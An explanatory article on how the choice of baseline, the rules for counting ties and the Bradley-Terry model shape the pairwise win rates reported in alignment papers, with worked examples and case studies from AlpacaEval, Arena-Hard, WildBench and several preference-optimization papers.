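# How the Choice of Baseline Inflates Pairwise Win Rates in Alignment Evaluation

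## How a pairwise comparison produces a win rate

In a pairwise comparison, a judge, who may be a person or a language model, reads two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the answer of the model under evaluation, with a tie usually counting as half a win. Alignment researchers, who train models to behave as people want, rely heavily on win rates because answers in open conversation can't be checked against a list of correct ones. A typical paper on a new alignment method reports that the new model beat some other model on 65% or 80% of prompts.

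The model or training method under evaluation is the candidate, and the model it is compared against is the baseline. The win rate depends on both, so a weaker baseline raises it even when the candidate has not changed. This is easy to forget when a paper puts the win rate beside the new method's name in the abstract and names the baseline only in an appendix.

### From prompts to a percentage

The evaluator starts with a fixed set of prompts, usually several hundred. The candidate answers each prompt once. The baseline does the same, or the evaluator loads its answers from a file. For each prompt, the judge sees the request and the two answers, labelled only A and B, and picks the better one or, where the instructions allow it, declares a tie. The evaluator records 1 for each verdict in the candidate's favour and 0 for each verdict against it, and the win rate is the average over all the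 prompts. Judges can favour an answer because of its position (position bias), so evaluators shuffle the order or have the judge compare every pair twice, once in each order.

The win rate measures how often a candidate's answer beats the baseline's, but not by how much. A candidate whose answers are slightly better on every prompt scores 100%, while one whose answers are far better on half the prompts and slightly worse on the rest scores 50%.

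Pairwise comparison can be used to evaluate answers to tasks that have no single correct response. Arithmetic and multiple-choice answers can be marked right or wrong, but Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, object that such closed-ended tasks miss the open-ended way people actually use these systems. A good wedding speech, for example, may share hardly a sentence with a reference answer. The same problem arises in science, and *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark on which models propose hypotheses, uses pairs partly to avoid matching answers to a reference.

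The judge could instead score each answer separately, say from 0 to 100, but many answers would tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that separate scoring gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a test on 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 almost always chose one answer when asked directly which was better, even though it could declare a tie. Its choices recovered information that the coarse scores had hidden. The paper also acknowledges that side-by-side comparison amplifies the judge's biases on some tasks and with some prompts. A judge that nearly always picks a winner may be choosing by tone or length when the answers otherwise differ little.

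### Five kinds of baseline

Any source of a second answer can serve as a baseline. Five kinds are commonly used, and a win means something different against each.

| Baseline | Question that a win answers |
|---|---|
| A fixed leaderboard model, sometimes called the anchor | Does the candidate write better answers than a familiar model that every other entry also faced? |
| The starting model, as it stood before the alignment method under test | Did this training improve the answers? |
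| Reference answers stored in a dataset | Does the candidate improve on what a person or another model once wrote for these prompts? |
| A rival method | Should a developer use this method or the alternative? |
| An earlier version of the same model | Is the new version better than the one it replaces? |

A high win rate over the model that training started from can show that training helped without showing that the method is much better than the alternatives. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way of choosing which data to train on. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B first on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and compared each finished model with the first-stage model. On one set of prompts, the model trained on the 64% of pairs chosen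 by their method won 87.08% of the time, while a model trained on a random 64% won 75.93%. Most of the margin over the first-stage model therefore came from preference training itself, which readers can see only because the paper reports both win rates.

An evaluation can also compare systems directly instead of through a third model. In *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026), which evaluates systems that produce documents, slides and videos, the judge compares every pair of systems on every shared task. This requires N(N − 1)/2 match-ups for N systems, so ten systems need 45, whereas ten systems that all face one outside baseline need ten. A leaderboard with a fixed baseline can also add a new system without rerunning the older entries. Fixed baselines are so common more because they save work than because the chosen model has any special merit.

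A starting model lacks only the training under test, while an earlier version, such as last year's release, may differ from the current model in size, data and several stages of training. A win over an earlier version therefore shows progress but doesn't show which change caused it.

### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Two benchmarks supply the prompts for much of this literature, and each comes with a default baseline.

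AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions with software that runs the comparison automatically. Its first version used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as the baseline. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. On the first version's leaderboard, GPT-4 won 95.3% of the time, Vicuna-13B 70.4% and Alpaca-7B 26.5%. The baseline scored exactly 50.0%, with a standard error of zero, because the software counts identical outputs as half a win for each side. Users can replace the default baseline with any other file of reference outputs, and the software will compute a win rate against those.

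Arena-Hard draws on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Li and colleagues sorted 200,000 of these questions into about 4,000 topics. A language model then scored each question on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, and the researchers drew two questions from each of 250 high-scoring topics. Most of the resulting 500 questions were technical. The baseline was GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4.

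LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* explains that the judge first writes its own answer to the prompt and then picks one of five labels, which run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Heavy defeats count more against a candidate than narrow ones. The judge compares each pair in both orders, for a total of 1,000 judgments per candidate. LMSYS then fits a Bradley-Terry model, described below, and converts the result into a win rate against GPT-4-0314. In the spring of 2024, win rates on the leaderboard ranged from 82.6% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo down to 3.0% for the small model Gemma-2B.

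The second version of Arena-Hard has 750 prompts and adds creative writing to the mathematics and coding, according to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). Its default baseline appears to be OpenAI's o3-mini for at least part of the set, because a third-party listing, Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, gives o3-mini a score of exactly 50, which is what a baseline gets against itself. Another model could also score 50 if it were evenly matched with the baseline.

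Researchers override Arena-Hard's defaults. *SPARD* (2026) uses the creative-writing prompts with GPT-4o as the judge and OpenAI's o1 as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues used the 500 prompts of the first version with their own starting models as baselines, and report win rates above 80% for an 8-billion-parameter model. On the LMSYS leaderboard, a different 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 20.6% against GPT-4-0314. Both figures are win rates on Arena-Hard, a term that specifies the prompts but not the baseline. Because the models and judges also differ, the gap between the two figures does not measure the effect of the baseline.

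### What happens to a tie

Suppose a candidate wins on 62 of 100 prompts, ties on 10 and loses on 28 (invented numbers). Three formulas are in use, and each gives a different win rate.

| Rule | Calculation | Candidate's win rate | Baseline's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as half a win | (62 + 5) / 100 | 67% | 33% |
| Ties drop out | 62 / 90 | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| Only wins count | 62 / 100 | 62% | 28% |

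A seven-point spread is as large as many of the gains that papers report. Under the wins-only rule, the two systems' win rates also don't add up to 100% when there are ties, so evenly matched systems can both score below 50%. Two equally good systems that tie on a tenth of the prompts would each score 45%.

The gap between scores under different tie rules widens as ties become more frequent. In another invented example, with 40 wins, 50 ties and 10 losses, the candidate scores 65% if ties count as half a win, 80% if they are excluded and 40% if only wins count. The same verdicts could therefore be described as a solid lead, an overwhelming lead or a loss. Counting ties as half is arguably the best standard rule because it includes every prompt and keeps 50% as the point of equality.

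Recent papers disagree on how to count ties. Zhang and colleagues count a tie as half a win. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts only wins in the numerator but keeps ties in the denominator. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (November 2026) applies the same wins-only rule to automated research agents. It compares the agents' task scores instead of using a judge, and ties are so rare (4 of 168 pairs on one of its two benchmarks) that the choice of rule barely changes the result. The choice would matter more with a judge that often declares ties.

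Evaluators who show each pair in both orders must also decide how to count prompts on which the judge contradicts itself by preferring whichever answer came first. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) records such a prompt as a tie and splits it equally, while Huo and colleagues discard it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 prompts the candidate wins 50 in both orders, loses 20 in both and ties on 10, while the verdict flips with the order on the remaining 20. The first treatment gives (50 + 15) / 100, or 65%, and the second gives 50 / 80, or 62.5%. For unreadable verdicts, *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, asks the judge once more and then records a tie.

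Finally, some evaluators grade the verdicts. *Before the Action* gives a side 1 for a significantly better answer, 0.75 for a better one, 0.5 for a tie, 0.25 for a worse one and 0 for a significantly worse one. If 20 of the earlier candidate's 62 wins and 8 of its 28 losses were significant, its average would fall from 67% to 61.5%, because most of its wins were narrow. AlpacaEval 2.0 computes a continuous preference from the probabilities that the judge model assigns to its possible verdicts, so a nearly even split counts as about one half. These scores carry more information than a count of wins, but they no longer measure the share of prompts that the candidate won, even though they are usually still called win rates.

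A paper can remove most of this guesswork by giving the counts. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which evaluates models on Arena-Hard and counts ties as half, also computes how often the judge used each of the five labels. Anyone with those frequencies can work out the win rate under any rule for counting the labels.

### Log-odds and the Bradley-Terry probability

Percentages are a poor measure of how far apart two systems are. A rise from 50% to 60% takes the candidate from one win per loss to one and a half, while a rise from 89% to 99%, also ten points, takes it from about eight wins per loss to 99.

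Log-odds put such differences on a more even scale. The log-odds of a win rate p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is the ratio of wins to losses when each tie counts as half a win and half a loss. They are zero at 50%, positive above and negative below, and have no upper or lower limit. A win rate of 67% corresponds to log-odds of 0.71, and the baseline's 33% to −0.71. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.50.

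The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects log-odds to the systems themselves. It gives each system i a single number, its strength s_i, and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

Equivalently, the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two strengths. If the candidate has a strength of 1.2 and the baseline a strength of 0.5, the difference is 0.7 and the win probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)), or about 67%. Strengths of 11.2 and 10.5 would give the same probability. Because only the difference matters, whoever fits the model has to set the zero point by convention, for instance by setting the baseline's strength to 0.

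The formula is also used in alignment training. A reward model is a network that scores answers so that training can push a language model towards high-scoring ones. Huo and colleagues explain that it typically learns from pairs of answers through a Bradley-Terry loss, which uses the two answers' scores as the strengths in the formula. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's.

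Describing a system by one number is a strong simplification, since a model may be good at code and poor at verse. It is still useful for thinking about baselines because the formula contains only two quantities, the candidate's strength s_i and the baseline's strength s_j. If s_i is fixed, any change in the predicted win rate comes from s_j.

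## How a weaker baseline raises the win rate

In the Bradley-Terry formula, replacing the baseline with one that is one unit weaker adds one to every candidate's log-odds of winning. The resulting gain in percentage points depends on the candidate's original win rate. A candidate that wins half its comparisons against one baseline will, with the same answers, win 73% if the baseline is one unit weaker, 88% if it is two units weaker and 95% if it is three units weaker.

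### Two methods against a range of baselines

In this invented example, alignment method A has strength 0.5 and method B has strength 0.3. Against a baseline of strength −2, A leads by 2.5, so its win rate is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.5)), or 92.4%. B leads by 2.3 and wins 90.9% of the time. Against a baseline of strength 0, A wins 62.2% of the time and B wins 57.4%. Head to head, A leads B by 0.2 and wins 55.0% of the time.

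| Baseline's strength | A's win rate | B's win rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 0.2 |
| −2 | 92.4% | 90.9% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 62.2% | 57.4% | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 18.2% | 15.4% | 2.8 |

Moving from the baseline of strength 0 to the one of strength −2 raises both scores by at least 30 points and shrinks the gap between them from 4.8 points to 1.5. A paper that uses the weaker baseline can therefore report much higher scores, but its readers will find it harder to choose between the methods.

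The gap shrinks because the curve that converts strength into a win rate flattens towards the top. The curve's slope at a win rate of p, found by differentiating the formula, is p(1 − p). At 50% the slope is 0.25, so an advantage of 0.2 in strength adds about 5 percentage points. At 60% the slope is 0.24 and the same advantage adds 4.8 points. At 92% the slope is about 0.07 and the advantage adds only 1.5 points. For example, method B already wins on 91 of every 100 prompts against the baseline of strength −2. A can pull ahead only by winning some of the remaining nine, however much better its answers are on the other 91.

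The compression disappears when the win rates are converted to odds. Against the baseline of strength −2, A has 12.2 wins per loss and B has 10.0, a ratio of 1.22. Against the baseline of strength 0, they have 1.65 and 1.35, which gives the same ratio. A also has 1.22 wins per loss when it faces B directly. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a reader who knows both win rates against the same baseline can subtract their log-odds and recover A's 55.0% win rate against B. But with a few hundred prompts and a very weak baseline, sampling noise can be larger than the difference between A and B.

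Since p(1 − p) also falls as p drops below 50%, a weaker baseline can widen the gap between candidates that were losing to the old one. For example, in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with a procedure that rates a model's own answers alongside a stronger model's answer, then trains on pairs with clearly different ratings. Even after full training, the better model won only 45.3% of the time against GPT-4o. In separate runs, all judged by GPT-4o, the researchers removed or restricted parts of the procedure. These changes lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points against GPT-4o and by 9 to 19 points against GPT-4-0613, an older and weaker model. The affected parts therefore look considerably more important when the baseline is weaker.

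The ratio of two gains also depends on the baseline. Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with open models as the rater during training and calculated what share of the improvement remained. For their Llama model, 62% remained with GPT-4o as the baseline and 45% with GPT-4-0613. For their Mistral model, 82% remained with GPT-4o as the baseline and all of it with GPT-4-0613. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that a weaker baseline should raise this share, which happened for Mistral but not for Llama. Each figure comes from a single training run, so noise may explain the discrepancy.

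### What a win rate of 92.4% supports

Papers use high win rates to support at least three claims: that the method beats the baseline it was tested against, that it is good, and that it is better than its rivals. Method A's 92.4% win rate supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

A's win rate of 92.4% is strong evidence that A beats this baseline, at least on these prompts and according to this judge. If the baseline is the system now in use, that is a good reason to replace it. But beating a sufficiently weak baseline shows little about a method, because almost any competent method would do it. B, for example, wins 90.9% of its comparisons against the same baseline.

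A's win rate doesn't measure how good A is, because the formula contains only the difference between the two strengths. A method with a strength of −5 would also score 92.4% against a baseline with a strength of −7.5, though the judge might mostly be choosing the less bad of two bad answers. A win rate is evidence of quality only when the reader knows from another source how good the baseline is. If doctors have already found a baseline's medical answers to be accurate, a model that beats it 92.4% of the time is probably good.

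A's 92.4% win rate does not show whether A is better than its rivals until someone tests the rivals too. Suppose one paper tests B against the baseline of strength −2 and reports 90.9%, while another tests A against the baseline of strength 0 and reports 62.2%. A reader who compares only these headline numbers will conclude that B is better, because its win rate is almost 29 points higher, although A would beat B in a direct comparison. Readers could make the same mistake with the Arena-Hard scores of the two 8-billion-parameter models in the previous section.

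A shared baseline prevents that error, but the gap in our example is still only 1.5 points, which looks like a tie, even though A would win 55 of every 100 direct comparisons. To learn whether a new method improves on a particular older one, the evaluator can compare the two directly. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) also recommend this in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, and add that evaluators should then draw no conclusions about pairs of models they did not compare.

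### The same judge with three baselines

The invented example assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. A real test requires comparing models against several baselines while keeping the judge and prompts fixed. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) did this for 40 language models on 1,024 tasks taken from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo judged each model against three baselines of very different ability: GPT-4 Turbo itself, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat.

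The resulting score is a net reward instead of a win rate. A model earns 1 for an answer much better than the baseline's, 0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, −0.5 for a slightly worse one and −1 for a much worse one. The benchmark averages these rewards and multiplies by 100, so a score of 0 means the model and the baseline are level. Here are the scores of two of the stronger models and two of the weakest.

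| Model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama-2-70B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 46.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | −19.0 | 31.9 | 50.2 |
| *Gap* | *20.5* | *14.4* | *9.1* |
| Gemma-7B | −78.4 | −55.8 | −36.8 |
| Gemma-2B | −87.8 | −73.6 | −60.8 |
| *Gap* | *9.4* | *17.8* | *24.0* |

Every score rises from left to right as the baseline gets weaker. Llama-3-70B goes from clearly losing to clearly winning with the same answers. The gap between the two strong models shrinks by more than half, as in the invented example. The gap between the two Gemma models, which lose to all three baselines, more than doubles because a weaker baseline brings them closer to an even contest.

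These scores also provide a rough check on the claim that changing the baseline shifts every candidate's log-odds by the same amount. Adding 100 to a score and halving the result converts it to a 0-to-100 scale where a tie is 50, much like a win rate. On that scale, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Llama-2-70B-chat as the baseline raises GPT-4o's score by 29 points and Gemma-2B's by less than 14. In log-odds, however, GPT-4o gains 1.33, Llama-3-70B 1.49, Gemma-7B 1.34 and Gemma-2B 1.32. The shift is between about 1.2 and 1.5 for all 26 models with scores against both baselines in the main results table.

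The agreement is close for such a simple model, especially since the Bradley-Terry formula describes wins and losses, while these scores also reflect the size of each win. The shifts are not identical, perhaps partly because some models do unusually well or badly against a particular opponent. But most of the difference between the columns is what we would expect if each system had a single strength and only the baseline had changed.

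### AlpacaEval's change of baseline

In a better-known but much less tidy case, AlpacaEval replaced its default baseline, text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 Turbo on 3 January 2024. Its maintainers wanted a harder benchmark that better reflected the state of the art. The table compares two models' win rates on the first version's leaderboard with those that *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports for the same models against the new baseline.

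| Model | Against text-davinci-003 | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% | 71.7 | 4.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.5% | 2.6% | 23.9 | 2.6 |

GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 95.3% to 23.6% over the New Year because the baseline changed, not because the model got worse. Both figures were correct, but a reader who saw either one without the baseline's name would have badly misjudged the model.

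If each model had a single strength and the judge had stayed the same, the two falls in log-odds would have been equal. GPT-4's fall of 4.2 was much larger than Alpaca-7B's fall of 2.6. A fall of 2.6 would have left GPT-4 with a win rate of 60%, and a fall of 4.2 would have left Alpaca-7B with about 0.5%.

But this case doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because AlpacaEval changed the judge at the same time. It switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, rewrote the judge's instructions and replaced the judge's yes-or-no verdicts with the graded preferences described earlier.

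The graded preferences could explain part of the mismatch. If a judge gives the baseline's answer a 90% chance of being better on every prompt, the candidate scores 0% under yes-or-no verdicts and 10% under graded ones. Graded preferences therefore raise the scores of the weakest models, which may be one reason Alpaca-7B fell less than the formula predicts. GPT-4 also judged its own answers in the first version, a problem covered in a later section.

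Lin and colleagues kept one judge for all three baselines, and the much more even shifts in their data support the same conclusion. This evidence is not conclusive, because the prompts and most of the models were different and the baselines were closer together in strength. The AlpacaEval figures do show how far a familiar score can move when a benchmark's maintainers update its defaults. A new judge alone seems very unlikely to have lowered the score from 95.3% to 23.6%, so the stronger baseline very probably caused most of the fall.

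### The order of models and the level of their scores

Win rates against the same baseline are still useful for ranking models. If a single number describes each model's strength, changing the baseline changes every win rate but not the ranking. In the table of invented win rates above, A has a higher win rate than B in every row.

Real leaderboards come reasonably close to this. Lin and colleagues compared their ranking of 14 models with the Chatbot Arena ranking, using the Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.965 with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, 0.982 with Claude 3 Haiku and 0.965 with Llama-2-70B-chat. Changing the baseline moved individual scores by dozens of points but hardly affected how well the ranking matched human votes. Dubois and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval with its new baseline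 and judge, before any correction for answer length.

These correlations are good evidence that a win rate can rank models of widely varying quality, but weaker evidence that it can rank models of similar quality. A ranking that runs from GPT-4o down to Gemma-2B can correlate very highly with human votes even if it puts several pairs of neighbours in the wrong order, and papers on new alignment methods usually compare models this close. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 baselines on the same prompts and found that some preserve the order of models considerably better than others.

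There is also a theoretical defence of win rates. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask what preference data can tell us about a model if we add no further assumptions. The data consist of prompts, pairs of answers and labels saying which answer somebody preferred. Zhang and Ranganath lay down two requirements for any measure based on such data. When there is only one prompt and each side has only one possible answer, the measure must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the candidate's answer. And when there are many prompts and answers, the measure must weight each of them by how often it occurs. They prove that only one family of measures meets both requirements:

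score = average of h(P(the judge prefers the candidate's answer to the baseline's)).

The average runs over prompts, the candidate's answers and the baseline's answers. h can be any strictly increasing function, and if it leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate.

This argument is mainly against measures that fail the test, such as ranking accuracy, the share of stored answer pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that ranking accuracy rises with the win rate early in training, but that the two move in opposite directions once the model is far from its starting point. This makes sense because the trained model may rarely write answers like the stored ones. A win rate uses answers the model does write,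 which is an advantage over measures that save compute by not generating any.

The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer win rates to other measures of preference. It doesn't determine which baseline to use, since the baseline's answers are part of the definition and the proof works for any baseline. It also doesn't give any particular score a fixed meaning. Because h can be any increasing function, the same data could produce a score of 0.92, the log-odds of 0.92 or the cube of 0.92, and all three would meet the two requirements.

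A second result by Zhang and Ranganath concerns the choice of baseline. If every answer has a score and preferences between answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the model with the highest possible win rate against one baseline also has the highest possible win rate against every other. This is reassuring for somebody designing a training objective, since the ideal model does not depend on the baseline. Evaluators, however, compare imperfect models. Even under the same assumption, a model whose answers are always decent and one that alternates between brilliant and terrible answers can swap ranks when the baseline changes. Zhang and Ranganath also point out that the assumption may be false.

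Another response is to accept that the level of a win rate is arbitrary and convert it to a different baseline. Dubois and colleagues fit AlpacaEval's judgments with a formula similar to the Bradley-Terry model, adding terms for answer length and instruction difficulty. After estimating the terms for every model, they can predict the win rate of any model on the leaderboard against any other, and so recompute the leaderboard for a different baseline. This is a sensible way to make old results comparable with new ones, but it relies heavily on the formula because all the judgments used to fit it involve the same baseline.

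The human checks on AlpacaEval have a similar limitation. They used about 17,700 human verdicts on the answers of 22 models, and the automatic judge's win rates had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the human judges. But every comparison was against text-davinci-003. The test shows that the automatic judge ranks models much as people do when both use that baseline. The data don't show whether people would have ranked the models the same way against another baseline, and AlpacaEval's documentation acknowledges that this validation does not establish whether win rates against a reference model are a good way to evaluate models.

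## Starting models and dataset answers as baselines

A leaderboard needs a shared baseline, but researchers testing a new training method often compare against the model they started with or the answers in their dataset. Both are easy to obtain and can provide a useful comparison, but their quality varies widely from one paper to the next.

### What the starting model isolates

The starting model for preference training has the same size, pretraining and first round of fine-tuning as the finished model. If both answer the same prompts under the same settings, preference training must account for any win rate clearly above 50% for the finished model. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *MixDPO* for using their own fine-tuned models as baselines.

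Imai and colleagues' method, MixDPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without training a separate reward model. It uses a fixed number, β, to represent how sharply people distinguish better answers from worse ones. Because people hold some preferences more strongly than others, MixDPO draws β from a distribution that it learns during training. Imai and colleagues tried two shapes for that distribution, log-normal and gamma, on two small models and three datasets. GPT-4 Turbo judged each trained model against its starting model.

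| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

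The third row shows why the starting model is a useful baseline. With Pythia on the Community Alignment data, DPO lost to the untrained starting model nearly two times in three. The gamma version scored almost 12 points more than DPO, but that only brought it roughly level with the starting model, so a developer could have skipped preference training and done about as well. Comparing the methods only with each other would have shown only the gain over DPO.

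A win over the starting model still doesn't prove that training on preferences caused the improvement, since the finished model has also trained on more text. To control for this, Rafailov and colleagues took a model already fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts and fine-tuned it further on the preferred summaries alone. The model did not improve significantly, so extra training on good summaries probably doesn't explain DPO's gains on that task.

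The starting model's quality also varies from paper to paper. Chen and colleagues note that some developers fine-tune it on a broad mix of outside datasets. Others use only the preferred answers from the preference data. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two teams both finish with models of strength 0, but one started at −0.5 and the other at −1.5. The first would report a 62% win rate over its starting model and the second would report 82%. The second team's training added more, but its final model is no better for users.

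### The same models against GPT-4

*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of win rate side by side. The researchers had GPT-4 propose about 100 loss functions, the formulas that preference training minimizes, and kept the most promising. They call their favourite DiscoPOP. Each run began with the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, and they compared the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.0 with both GPT-4 and that starting model. Here are five of the eleven models.

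| Training method | Against GPT-4 | Against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.2% | 78.7% |
| DPO, official release of the same recipe | 12.0% | 75.8% |
| DiscoPOP | 13.2% | 79.3% |
| PADLL, another discovered loss | 14.1% | 81.1% |
| PFL, the weakest discovered loss | 8.2% | 68.3% |

DPO beat its starting model almost four times in five but GPT-4 only about one time in nine. (Part of the first figure reflects longer answers: a correction for length lowers it to 63.3%.)

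The right-hand column is weak evidence that any one method is better than the others. All eleven models beat the starting model at least 68% of the time, including those trained with losses that performed badly in the comparison. DiscoPOP leads DPO by 2.0 points against GPT-4, where each score has a standard error of about 1.0 point, but by only 0.6 points against the starting model, where the standard error is about 1.3 points. The official DPO model, trained with the same recipe, scored 3 points below Lu and colleagues' own DPO run against the starting model, a larger difference than the one between that run and DiscoPOP.

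If we convert both columns to log-odds, replacing GPT-4 with the starting model as the baseline adds between 3.1 and 3.4 for each of the eleven models, close to the constant shift that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. This shift implies that the starting model would have beaten GPT-4 about 4% of the time. Preference training therefore raised the win rate against GPT-4 from roughly 4% to between 8% and 14%, which is a real improvement but still leaves every model far behind GPT-4.

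### AlpacaEval 2.0 with a different baseline

Imai and colleagues also call their measure the "AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate". They kept the benchmark's usual judge, but used 425 test prompts from each of their datasets instead of its instructions, and their starting models instead of its default baseline.

A Llama model with one billion parameters scores 73.8% when the baseline is an earlier version of itself. GPT-4 scored 23.6% against the leaderboard's default baseline, which is harder to beat.

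The substitution is legitimate. AlpacaEval's software allows it, and the paper's evaluation section names the baseline and explains the choice. But the abstract reports a gain of "+11.2 points" without naming the baseline, and neither the results table nor its caption names it. A reader who copies a figure from that table into a list of AlpacaEval 2.0 scores will be comparing scores measured against different baselines. Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by naming the baseline above each column.

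The familiar name also makes the new test seem somewhat better validated than it is. Imai and colleagues defend their measure by citing earlier evidence that AlpacaEval win rates correlate closely with human judgments. That evidence comes from AlpacaEval's own instructions and default baselines. It gives some reason to trust the judge, but it doesn't show that the judge ranks models well on PRISM, whose prompts deliberately include controversial subjects.

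### Summaries written by Reddit users

Another problem with reference answers is that their quality depends on who wrote them and why. Reddit users sometimes end a long post with a summary marked "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took such posts from an existing dataset and used the posters' own summaries as the baseline. To limit the influence of length, they kept only posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 123,169 posts.

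"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" first fine-tuned models to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. It then trained a reward model on human comparisons and used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train the summarizers to score highly on it. Paid raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the users' own summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate, was preferred 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback was preferred about 65% of the time, even after correcting for length.

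The human-written summaries were not especially good, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds. On a seven-point scale, raters gave the top mark to 23% of these summaries, compared with 20% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them and 45% for the feedback-trained model of the same size. The posters had also written their summaries for readers who had the full post, while the raters judged how well a summary would serve somebody who could read nothing else.

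Stiennon and colleagues found a worse mismatch in CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of news articles with reference summaries. Their raters gave the first three sentences of the article an average score of 6.23 out of seven, and the reference summary 5.54. Adjusting for length reduced the first score to 5.68, which was still slightly higher, so a program that copies three sentences can score higher than a human-written baseline on this dataset. The researchers then examined the 20 cases, out of 143, in which the opening sentences had won by three points or more. Thirteen of the references left out a key point, often because they were originally written as website highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article.

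Three years later, Rafailov and colleagues used the Reddit summaries to compare DPO with PPO. They trained GPT-J with each method and had GPT-4 judge the results against the posters' summaries. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest token. The 61% matches the earlier result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but the match means little because the earlier result came from human judges rather than GPT-4.

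Under the Bradley-Terry model, subtracting the log-odds of 57% from those of 61% gives DPO a predicted win rate of 54% against PPO. Rafailov and colleagues also compared the two directly, with DPO at a temperature of 0.25.

| Evidence | DPO's win rate over PPO |
|---|---|
| Predicted from the two win rates against Reddit summaries | 54% |
| GPT-4, asked also which summary was more concise | 54% |
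| GPT-4, asked only which summary was better | 47% |
| Human raters | 58% |

The prediction matches GPT-4's direct verdict when GPT-4 is given the same instructions as in the main experiment. Human raters favoured DPO somewhat more strongly, at 58%, but this is compatible with 54% because the standard error with 272 responses is about 3 points. The Reddit summaries worked well as a baseline because they were close in strength to both methods. The judge's instructions mattered more, since GPT-4 narrowly preferred PPO when given the simpler wording.

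In 2024, Lu and colleagues reported much higher scores on the same task. Their DPO model beat the dataset's summaries 88.3% of the time, but beat its own starting model only 54.4% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that the starting model would have beaten the dataset's summaries about 86% of the time, so nearly all of the 88.3% reflects how good the model was before preference training. The starting model was the harder baseline here, the reverse of the AlpacaEval result.

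It is also unclear whether the posters wrote the summaries in this baseline. Lu and colleagues call the summaries "human-generated preferences" in one place and "human-chosen" in another. They drew their data from a set of human comparisons between summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues' inventory of such comparisons shows that models wrote many of the summaries. The 88.3% and Rafailov and colleagues' 61% may therefore involve different baselines as well as different models, even though both appear under the name TL;DR.

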